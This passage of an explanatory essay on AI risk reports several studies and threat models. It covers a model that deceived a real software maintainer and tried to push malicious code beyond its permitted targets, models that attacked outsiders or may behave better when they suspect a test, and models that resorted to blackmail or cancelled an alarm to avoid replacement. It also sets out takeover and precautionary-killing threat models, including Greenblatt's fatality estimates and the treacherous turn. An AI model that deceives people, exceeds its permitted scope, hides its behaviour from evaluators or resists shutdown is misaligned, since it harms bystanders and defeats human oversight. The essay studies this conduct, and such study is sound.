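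AISI concluded that the model did all this to complete its task. The task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to think that no permitted solution existed. But the model also went outside the challenge in other runs, where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly, so that can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the model to leave outsiders alone, because AISI hadn't thought it needed to be told.

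The model tried to deceive the maintainer because it needed his approval, not as a precaution. He wasn't threatening to shut it down, and he didn't know it existed until it approached him. He was useful to it, much as people are useful to Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left. Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of AIs depends on them cooperating, and here a few did so without being asked. But they all had the same assignment, and cooperating on that is much easier than cooperating in a secret war against humanity.

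### Telling the model that the person was real

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was deceiving as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) asked why the model had pursued the attack. If the model had made an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident. A model working on a long task regularly writes a summary of what it has done and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts to it, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary, with a simulator in place of the real internet.

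With about four such additions, Mythos 5, when asked separately, usually answered that the attack was outside its task and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task instead, it kept attacking. Even with 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed.

Adding a section to the summary that told Mythos 5 not to attack worked much better, and the model then continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The instruction changed its behaviour far more than the facts did, which weakens the hope that an AI will spare people once it understands that it would hurt them. But the model usually stopped when told to, so it was far from determined to defy people.

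Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, six often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

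Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though a human who used such an assistant would have had the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one, all of them in favor of the maintainer being simulated.

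Confusion alone would probably have produced errors in both directions, so this is fairly good evidence of bias. The researchers think the bias came from a drive to finish the assigned task, but they lack the details of the model's training needed to confirm it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames motivated reasoning, along with a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

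The maintainer in the replays was simulated, so a model that ignored the added facts and said so was right. If it had worked this out, its behaviour might be weak evidence of how it would treat a real person. But Mythos 5 had already attacked a real person while calling him simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model says that nothing around it is real, particularly because some models also say this in ordinary use.

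### Whether newer models behave better

To find out how common this behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it attacked an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
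| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A low figure can reflect practical obstacles rather than restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, their written reasoning mainly cited such obstacles. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful or outside the task. More capable models can overcome more obstacles, which may be part of why OpenAI's figures rise from 0% to 7% to 32%. AISI had reported in September that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

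Anthropic's figures fell after Mythos 5. Better training could explain this, but so could a better ability to recognise tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of its runs that someone might be testing its alignment, while Anthropic's later models suggested this much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one. That would be a crude version of what Bostrom feared, though a model could also behave well in a test without any plan for afterwards.

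GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead be too high as a guide to what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were made up. It still broke the rules of the exercise, since the people it attacked were not permitted targets even within the simulation.

So the falling figures for Anthropic's models could be too low, and the rising figures for OpenAI's could be too high. As models get better at recognising simulations, it will become harder to tell whether results like these are too low or too high.

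### From harm done for a task to a plan against people

In all these cases a model did harm, or tried to, for a fairly small goal: keeping an office job, answering more questions, winning a game or solving a puzzle. Apart from avoiding replacement, the goals came from the people who set the task and lasted only as long as the task did. Premise 1 of the precautionary argument requires lasting goals, but none of the tests found a model that pursued a goal of its own from one task to the next, let alone one with a plan to remove humanity.

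Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. People had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this untrue. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts for similar or worse behaviour. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

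The rate of four cases in 481 million transcripts doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance, because in most of them the model could not reach a real computer. In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 had internet access and a very hard task, and it went beyond its limits in about a fifth of its runs.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Anthropic is assessing its own products, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

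An AI that was patiently hiding its plans would leave no trace in such a search, which is Danaher's objection to the treacherous turn. But the models in these tests don't seem to have been doing that. Mythos 5 wrote out its reasons for attacking the maintainer in text that AISI could read. It also took a considerable risk of exposure to solve a challenge that gave it no lasting power, when an AI with a secret plan against humanity would have done better to fail.

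The evidence could still matter for later systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some leading models may already resist shutdown in some situations, and considers what this implies about future ones. It is a modest step to expect that some future models will do the same unless developers intervene, but a much larger one to expect them to resist even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent). The precautionary argument requires the further assumption that an AI would attack before anyone had tried to shut it down.

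Mythos 5's behaviour gives some support to the larger step. If a model can state that an action will hurt somebody and still carry it out to solve a puzzle, knowing about the harm is not enough to stop it, and a more capable model with the same fault could do far more damage. Yet the harm was to one person's software project, and a plain instruction usually prevented it. Only the alarm scenario touches on whether the fault would extend to killing, and there the model had one enemy, a few minutes and almost no other way out. An AI worried about what people might do in ten years would have time to look for another way out.

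## Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how many people would die

An AI that had already taken over the world would have plenty of time, and it might let people live if doing so took few enough resources. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that about half of the people now alive would die if misaligned AIs took over, and he puts the chance of literal extinction at around 25%.

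Greenblatt's estimate that half of people would die is an average over many possible outcomes. An even chance of everyone or nobody dying would give the same average, so he isn't predicting that exactly half would die. He also counts some things as death that a doctor wouldn't, such as an AI rewiring people's brains to make them approve of it. He defines extinction as a takeover causing every human to die within 300 years.

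### How the figures combine

Greenblatt considers three ways people could die. The AI's industry might make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. The AI might want people dead or changed beyond recognition because training gave it some strange preference about humans. Killing people might also help the AI gain or keep power.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
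|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 30% |
| A wish to kill people | 4% | no figure, but an 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industry does not cause extinction. If the three causes are independent, humanity's chance of surviving all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. That leaves about a 22% chance of extinction, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%.

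In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die on average. Total deaths are 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%. He doesn't show how he got the 35%, but his other figures give the same number. Half of the 30% for industry comes from extinction. The other 15 percentage points fall in the 85% of cases where industry leaves survivors, so industry kills about 18% of people in those cases. The same calculation gives 21% for the takeover itself, and together they kill about 35%.

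### How much of this is precaution

Killing as a precaution falls under deaths from the takeover itself. Greenblatt includes in this category cases where an AI has won, but not completely, and kills most people because they still threaten it slightly. He also includes people killed because their deaths help the AI win, and people who die in failed takeover attempts along the way. He gives no separate figure for precautionary killing.

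The takeover adds only about four percentage points to the chance of extinction, far less than industry does. But it kills almost as many people on average, since 25% of humanity is about two billion people. So if Greenblatt is right, an AI that kills as a precaution is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. This fits RAND's study of extinction, in which the last survivors are the hardest to kill and the least dangerous to an AI.

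The 25% is very uncertain. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody, and that a weaker AI would probably kill more people because it would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing them. He found a comparison with human coups, which typically kill a small fraction of the population, moderately persuasive. Critics replied in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few citizens. But even those rulers need soldiers and miners, so the comparison works best for an AI that still depends on human workers.

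One commenter thought that killing people to make a takeover easier was by far the most plausible route to extinction. The commenter argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and a competing AI, and that a mass killing would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that in *AI 2027* a mass killing would hardly improve the AI's chances at any stage, because the AI can keep gaining power without one. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds more than killing 30%.

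### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that industrial growth would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent it. But he thinks a very weak reason might be enough for the AI to keep people alive. It could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, then move people into them and continue building. He thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

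A month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years. The AI would still lose some resources from the delay, because distant galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands. Greenblatt estimates that this loss is probably well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. Guarding people would add to the loss, but not by much, according to Christiano's estimate.

People in shelters might survive while the oceans boiled. Keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI, because it would have to do more of its early building in space. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a year, and he still puts the loss at about a billionth of the AI's resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use only a trillionth.

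### Why an AI might care enough

Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. It might care about them a little for their own sake. He points out that people put some weight on what other intelligent beings want, and thinks AIs could easily develop a similar preference even if developers made no special effort to instil one.

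The AI might also spare people because someone else could reward it for doing so, such as aliens it might one day meet who cared about humanity. Greenblatt also takes a stranger idea seriously, called acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate do each other favours because each predicts what the other would do. For example, an AI might spare humans because it expected distant civilisations to favour the goals of AIs that did so. He relies slightly more on trade than on kindness.

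He then allows a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. The chance that people survive rises a little because the AI might care about them a lot, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including the 15% chance that it kills everyone.

### Why slight concern doesn't help during a takeover

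During a takeover, sparing people could hurt the AI's prospects far more than a short delay would. Suppose it has a 90% chance of winning if it spares people and a 95% chance if it kills most of them. Sparing them then lowers its chance of getting everything it wants by five percentage points. That loss is fifty million times as large as a loss of one billionth, so an AI that would gladly build shelters after winning might still kill billions of people to win.

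Even an AI willing to give up a thousandth of everything for people would kill them if doing so improved its odds of taking over by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Greenblatt thinks that deaths from the takeover would be greatly reduced only if human survival were one of the AI's top priorities.

Once the AI is secure, it has almost nothing to gain by killing people as a precaution, as Christiano argued, so even slight concern for people can again help protect them. People are therefore in the most danger while the AI can kill them but is still unsure that it will keep power.

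### Higher estimates

Many of Greenblatt's critics think an AI is much less likely to care. One reader of Redwood Research's copy of the post accepted that slight concern might keep people alive, but put the chance of an AI having it at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that an AI would care about humans for their own sake only if a great deal of alignment work had succeeded, and that in that case the AI probably wouldn't have taken over.

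Replacing 85% with 15% in Greenblatt's calculation raises the chance that industry kills a large share of humanity from about 25% to almost 90%. His low estimate of extinction therefore depends heavily on this number, which nobody knows how to measure.

Another commenter doubted that an AI that cared only slightly about humans would do them even a favour that took few of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends all their fruit money on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Likewise, if a billionth of the reachable universe is a whole galaxy, an AI might like humans to survive but still prefer to have the galaxy.

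Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. For the businessman Bernard Arnault, whose wealth Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, the same share would be $77, and Arnault wouldn't give somebody $77 just because he could afford it.

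But refusing to give a stranger $77 is very different from killing one to save $77. Greenblatt told the commenter that he meant a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large those resources turned out to be. He thinks people have this kind of concern, since even those who mostly want to maximise the good in the world probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter thought this described humans reasonably well but was a poor description of AIs trained to maximise reward.

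The disagreement is about what a superintelligence would want, and none exists to examine. Greenblatt changed his estimates during the discussion. In one reply he gave roughly a 50% chance that an AI would be kind enough to want people alive, and in another 35%. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industry would cause extinction, or something very like it, to about 25%. If his other figures stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would rise from 22% to about 32%.

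MIRI adds that an AI could care about living things without caring about people in the right way. For example, it might value nearly all animals equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. A commenter on Greenblatt's post similarly noted that if an AI cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people, protecting them all would take many more resources.

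One reader estimated that an AI takeover would kill around 89% of people on average. He expected either relatively few people or nearly everyone to die, because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, and the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. In that case, the AI's industry would create the initial danger, but the AI would kill people as a precaution. This would require the AI to start boiling the oceans while people could still hurt it, and a patient AI would have good reason to disarm them first.

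### Impatient and competing AIs

Greenblatt assumes that the AI is patient when estimating how much it would lose by delaying. If it valued the future like the AI in Saklakov's main example, with γ = 0.99 and steps of one month, it would lose 1% of the value of its future by waiting a month, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. However, such an AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover that took years, and more reason to accept a deal with people.

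Competition could make even a patient AI hurry, as in the war between AIs that Christiano feared. Unless the AIs could all agree to slow down, each might let people die even though it would slightly prefer to keep them alive.

Competition could also make the takeover itself deadlier. With many rogue AIs in different situations, the chance that at least one would gain from a mass killing is higher. If ten AIs each had an independent 5% chance of being in that position, the chance that at least one was would be about 40%. A commenter added that each AI might accept a riskier plan for fear that another would strike first, and that one might start a nuclear war. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

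An AI might also fail to act on such a small priority. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations rarely do a good job of pursuing aims they care very little about, even when achieving them would take few resources. He thinks an AI organising a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

### Evan Hubinger's estimate

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company to warn about the danger. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". GDN Online reports that he considered the risk from existing models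 low and that he did not explain how a future AI would kill everyone.

Hubinger's 10% may well be more pessimistic than Greenblatt's 25%, even though it is lower. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over, while Hubinger also has to allow for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence within ten years, or that one turns out to be safe.

Greenblatt's 25% figure is the chance of extinction if a takeover happens, so the overall risk of extinction through takeover is that figure multiplied by the chance of a takeover. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the chance of takeover between 7% and 75%, depending on how hard people try to prevent it. This gives an overall risk between about 2% and 19%.

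Even then, the two estimates would measure different things. Hubinger's figure covers only cases in which everyone dies within ten years, while Greenblatt's includes deaths up to 300 years after a takeover. Hubinger might also include cases in which people use AI to kill everyone without the AI taking power.

Other well-known estimates depend on different conditions. Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, gives a 15% risk over three years that people catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI, and says that most people could then die (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). If that loss of control counts as a takeover in Greenblatt's sense, multiplying the 15% by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given a takeover yields about a 4% risk of extinction.

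In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs people could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. This is closer to an estimate of motive, since it assumes that such AIs exist. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives one of the lower figures, a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI either kills everyone or only takes away their power.

### What the numbers rest on

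Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, the way they can check estimates of car accidents. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people treat a senior researcher's percentage as an expert finding, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the risk at 10–20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

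Some of the people who give these numbers present them as rough. Christiano describes his as a way of communicating his beliefs, and says he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty" inside AI companies. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and was sorry that LessWrong featured them instead of something better.

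His estimate is still more useful than a single number, because readers can replace any part they disagree with and see how much the result changes. But this works much better for industrial growth than for precaution. He breaks the risk from industry into the chance that an AI has a reason to spare people and the chance that this reason is enough, whereas he supports his figure of 25% for deaths in the takeover itself only with general arguments and the comparison with coups.

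## Four films in which a machine turns on people

The best-known films about machines that kill their makers differ from each other and, in important ways, from the precautionary argument. Many people first meet the idea in a film, which makes the argument easy to dismiss as science fiction.

### What happens in the films

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault that doesn't seem to exist, and the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole discuss disconnecting it. They talk inside a closed pod where HAL can't hear them, but it reads their lips. HAL kills Poole during a spacewalk, locks Bowman out and turns off the hibernating crew members' life support. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and shuts HAL down by removing its modules one at a time.

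In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus detects a similar Soviet machine, Guardian, and the two begin to communicate. When the governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link, but too late to save a town in Siberia. The machines then merge and rule the world, promising people peace and plenty if they obey and death if they don't.

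In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots. In what appears to be a draft script on the website Movie script stuff, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided on extermination in a microsecond. He doesn't mention anyone trying to switch it off, but in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet's operators panic and try to shut it down when it becomes self-aware, 25 days after going online. It responds by launching missiles at Russia because it expects Russia to fire back at America.

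*The Matrix* (1999) is set long after machines won a war against people. The rebel leader Morpheus doesn't know which side struck first, but he knows that people darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power (transcript in Scraps from the Loft, *The Matrix (1999)*). The machines now grow people in pods for energy and keep their minds in a simulated world that most of them believe is real.

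| | *2001* | *Colossus* | *Terminator* films | *The Matrix* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What prompts the machine** | A plan to disconnect it | Governments cut its link to Guardian | People seem a threat (first film); operators try to shut it down (second) | Unknown |
| **Who moves first** | HAL, before the astronauts act | People, by cutting the link | Skynet (first film); people (second) | Unknown |
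| **Does it hide its intent?** | Briefly | Hardly at all | Survivors don't know who began the war | Only known to deceive its captives after the war |
| **Means** | A pod and the ship's life support | Nuclear threats, surveillance, executions | Nuclear war, then robots and camps | War, then captivity in a simulation |
| **Who survives** | Bowman | Almost everyone | Scattered groups and some prisoners | The captives and one free city |
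| **Why people can fight on** | Bowman can reach HAL's modules | People still service the missiles | Skynet can't find everyone | Rebels can hide underground and free captives |

### Fear of being switched off

HAL and the Skynet of the second film both kill to avoid being shut down, which is the motive in Saklakov's model. In the exchange reproduced in the University of Illinois' *hal dialog*, HAL tells Bowman that it knows about the plan to disconnect it and can't allow that.

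But HAL gives a further reason: "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." If that is sincere, HAL is protecting itself for the sake of its task, like Omohundro's chess robot. The film leaves open whether HAL is sincere. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL has orders to report information accurately and also to hide the mission's true purpose from Bowman and Poole. It reasons that it won't have to lie to them if they are dead. So in the novel HAL has a motive for killing that is separate from precaution.

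Skynet, the defence computer in the *Terminator* films, may not need a wish to live to turn on people. The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn* suggests that Skynet may have done what it was set up to do, which was to defend against all attacks. If designers tell a defence computer to stop every attack and forget to make an exception for themselves, it may treat their attempt to switch it off as an attack.

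In both these cases people have already decided on a shutdown, so the machine's attack is pre-emptive at most. The first *Terminator* film is closer to the full argument, because Skynet acts on what people might do. Skynet also attempts an extreme preventive strike when it is losing the war. It sends a killer back in time to murder Sarah Connor, the mother of future resistance leader John Connor, "before John was born" (from the second film's screenplay, quoted in an essay hosted by Rhizome).

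In *The Terminator*, Skynet can target one woman because it already knows how the war went. A real AI could only forecast, and it wouldn't know which of eight billion people would one day build a rival or find a way to shut it down. To protect itself, it would have to watch or kill far more people.

### Ruling people instead

Colossus meets the first five premises of the argument. Its lasting goal is to prevent war, and its makers hate how it pursues this. It finds out that they are trying to disable it, and it has enough missiles to kill a large part of humanity. Yet it lets almost everyone live. A film can't show that ruling people would work in reality, but it can show that the first five premises don't lead to mass killing by themselves. The argument also needs premise 6, that killing people takes fewer resources or is more certain to work than the alternatives.

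The film is also realistic about the weakness of deterrence. People are too frightened to attack Colossus openly, so they pretend to follow its orders while they start replacing the triggers in its missiles with fakes. Colossus detects this and detonates two missiles where they stand, killing thousands. Threats alone don't keep it safe, so it also relies on surveillance.

Colossus kills some of the people who might harm it. It orders the shooting of programmers who try to overload it, and of Guardian's designer, whom it considers redundant after he meets his American counterpart in secret. Greenblatt thought a takeover was more likely to kill part of humanity than all of it, and Colossus is a mild example of the former.

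Colossus also needs people to service its missiles and to build the much larger complex it wants on Crete. The film therefore doesn't indicate what Colossus would do with people if it had enough robots to replace them.

The machines in *The Matrix* have a worse reason to keep people alive, which is to use them as a source of power. All the energy in a human body comes from food, so the machines would have to put in at least as much energy as they got out. Morpheus says they also have a form of fusion, which could supply their power without people.

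The simulation makes more sense as a way of policing people, and Morpheus says its purpose is control. Prisoners who don't know they are in prison have little reason to rebel. If an AI wanted people alive for some other reason, such as the curiosity Shulman mentioned, a prison like this might be easier to run than one with visible guards. Still, some captives in the film escape.

### Why the machines strike early

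A film about a machine fighting people needs people who can fight back. HAL attacks while Bowman can still reach its memory modules and shut it down. Skynet starts a nuclear war that leaves enough survivors to form an army, which fits RAND's conclusion that nuclear weapons probably wouldn't kill everyone. Skynet then fights the survivors with robots they can destroy. Even in *The Matrix*, where the machines have already won, the rebels have a weapon that works against them, an electromagnetic pulse.

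The precautionary argument implies a much less dramatic attack that comes late, is hidden, and gives people no chance to resist. A faithful film would show the machine serving people very well for almost the whole running time, followed by a very short war. *AI 2027* comes close to this in writing, though most of its drama is about politics in the years before the attack.

An early attack can still be rational. Suppose the AI in the main example of Saklakov's model is certain to be shut down after the present step. Cooperating is then worth only one step's reward. If striking reduces its reward by the same amount, the AI gains by striking whenever its chance of success is above about 2%. HAL and the Skynet of the second film are in roughly this position, so they have good reason to fight even if they will probably lose.

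The machines' real mistake is making people suspicious in the first place. A machine that planned carefully wouldn't report a fault that didn't exist, or let its operators see anything alarming within a month of going online. The films show what a machine might do once people suspect it, but the argument is mainly about a machine that never gives them a reason to.

Skynet does use some deception. In the draft script, the survivors didn't know who had started the war. In the second film, Skynet provokes a Russian counterattack that does much of the killing, similar to how the AIs in Veld's scenario try to set countries against each other.

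### Whether a hidden attack is more plausible or only harder to test

Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn implies that an AI that hides its hostility until it is powerful is more plausible than the machines in the films, because an AI that showed its hostility early would be unlikely to become powerful. Danaher's objection implies that this scenario is also very hard to test.

The two answers are compatible. Bostrom describes how a capable AI would act if it were hostile, and he is probably right that it would hide its hostility. But this doesn't make a given AI more likely to be hostile. Good behaviour isn't a sign of a secret plan, because a harmless AI would behave well too.

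How far Danaher's objection applies depends on how well an AI can hide its hostility. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a particular AI is secretly hostile. If a hostile AI would never reveal itself, the chance is still 10% after a thousand clean tests. But if it would reveal itself in one test out of five, ten clean tests lower the chance to about 1%.

Researchers can partly measure this with present models. For example, they can train a model to conceal a goal and see whether another team discovers it. The results would be weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might hide its goals far better than any model they had studied. Nobody can test the last step, in which the AI kills everyone, without it happening.

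Kokotajlo, who takes the argument seriously, thinks a real attack might be a messy war, more like *The Terminator* than the ending of *AI 2027*. Such a war would probably come with more warning signs, which would make this version of the prediction easier to test.

### Resemblance to a film, and the opinion of experts

The argument can resemble a film and still be true. In 1865 Jules Verne published a novel in which three men leave Florida for the Moon in a shell fired from a giant gun. In 1968, the year *2001* was released, three men left Florida for the Moon in a rocket. The novel was a poor guide to how people would get there, but the fact that the trip had appeared in fiction was no evidence that it wouldn't happen.

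AI researchers influenced *2001*, which partly explains the resemblance. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, advised the filmmakers. So a film and a research paper may contain the same idea because both came from people who had thought about the same machines.

A better reason to be suspicious of the argument's likeness to films is that people tend to overestimate the chance of things they can easily picture, and these films have made a war with machines very easy to picture. Details make a story more convincing but less probable. If an AI has a 50% chance of being hostile, a hostile AI has a 50% chance of hiding it successfully, and one that hides it has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of the whole sequence is only 12.5%. That is a reason to examine each premise separately, as one should with any argument.

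The opposite mistake is to assume the argument is right because experts believe it, since experts can be badly wrong about the future of their own field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. People who worry about AI are also more likely to choose a career studying its dangers, so a survey of these researchers would probably find more worry than the evidence alone would produce.

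Most expert estimates don't concern precaution. Somebody could accept Hubinger's figure while thinking that an AI would kill people only for their resources. Expert concern is a good reason to take the argument seriously, since experts know how developers train AI models and how the models misbehave, but it can't replace evidence for the premises.

### Whether stories make models misbehave

Films may also affect AI more directly. A language model first learns by predicting huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of that text comes from the internet, where people have written a great deal about HAL and Skynet. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Alex Turner worries that training a model to predict writing about AIs with bad goals may make it more likely to adopt such goals itself.

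The model wouldn't have to believe it was in a story. *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* suggests that it might learn from fiction that an AI's goals diverge from its creators', then apply that pattern to real situations. *Are misaligned LLMs acting out sci-fi stories* points to an experiment in which a model trained on code with security flaws began to say that humans deserved to be enslaved by AIs. Nothing in the code was about enslaving anyone, so the idea must have come from elsewhere in its training. But this doesn't show that films were responsible, since the internet also contains human villains and serious writing about dangerous AI.

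In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect directly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and varied how much of the text was about AIs behaving well or badly. Adding more artificial documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding more about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%.

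Tice and colleagues found that post-training, the further training developers normally use to make a model helpful and safe, weakened the effects but didn't remove them. Because they controlled the models' training data, their experiment is much better evidence than a resemblance between a model's behaviour and a film. However, their models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the documents they added were artificial, so the experiment can't show how much difference *2001* or *The Terminator* makes.

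Anthropic now gives a similar explanation for why Claude Opus 4, in the 2025 tests described earlier, often used blackmail to avoid being replaced. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company thinks this came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. That could help explain why models from every developer sometimes behaved this way, since they were presumably all trained on much of the same text.

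Some readers told the AI Futures Project that publishing *AI 2027* might help cause the misalignment it warned about. The group replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that it has theoretical and empirical reasons not to be very concerned. In a comment on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Kokotajlo expected some people to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warns about AI, by claiming that the warnings are the real danger.

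In Anthropic's most extreme test, models cancelled an alarm and left a man to die in a server room, much as HAL turns off the crew's life support. If the models were imitating fiction, the test is weaker evidence that models reason their way to self-protection, but a model that copies HAL can do as much harm as one that works out a plan for itself.

An AI that copied the films would probably make open threats or attack too soon, and people would have a good chance of catching it, whereas an AI following the precautionary argument would wait. But models are also trained on papers about the treacherous turn and scenarios like *AI 2027*, from which they could learn to imitate patience and concealment.

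Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* points out that companies can't remove these stories from the internet, but could filter them out of their training data, along with research papers and news coverage about misaligned AI. Results from Tice and colleagues suggest that adding stories about well-behaved AIs could also help. Transformer warns that without such measures, a misaligned persona might lie dormant in a model until something triggers it. The model could then pass its tests without deceiving anyone, because none of the tests triggered the persona.

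Filtering would be less useful against a superintelligence. An AI clever enough to run a war could find the same reason to resist shutdown that Omohundro's chess robot has, even if it had never read about HAL.
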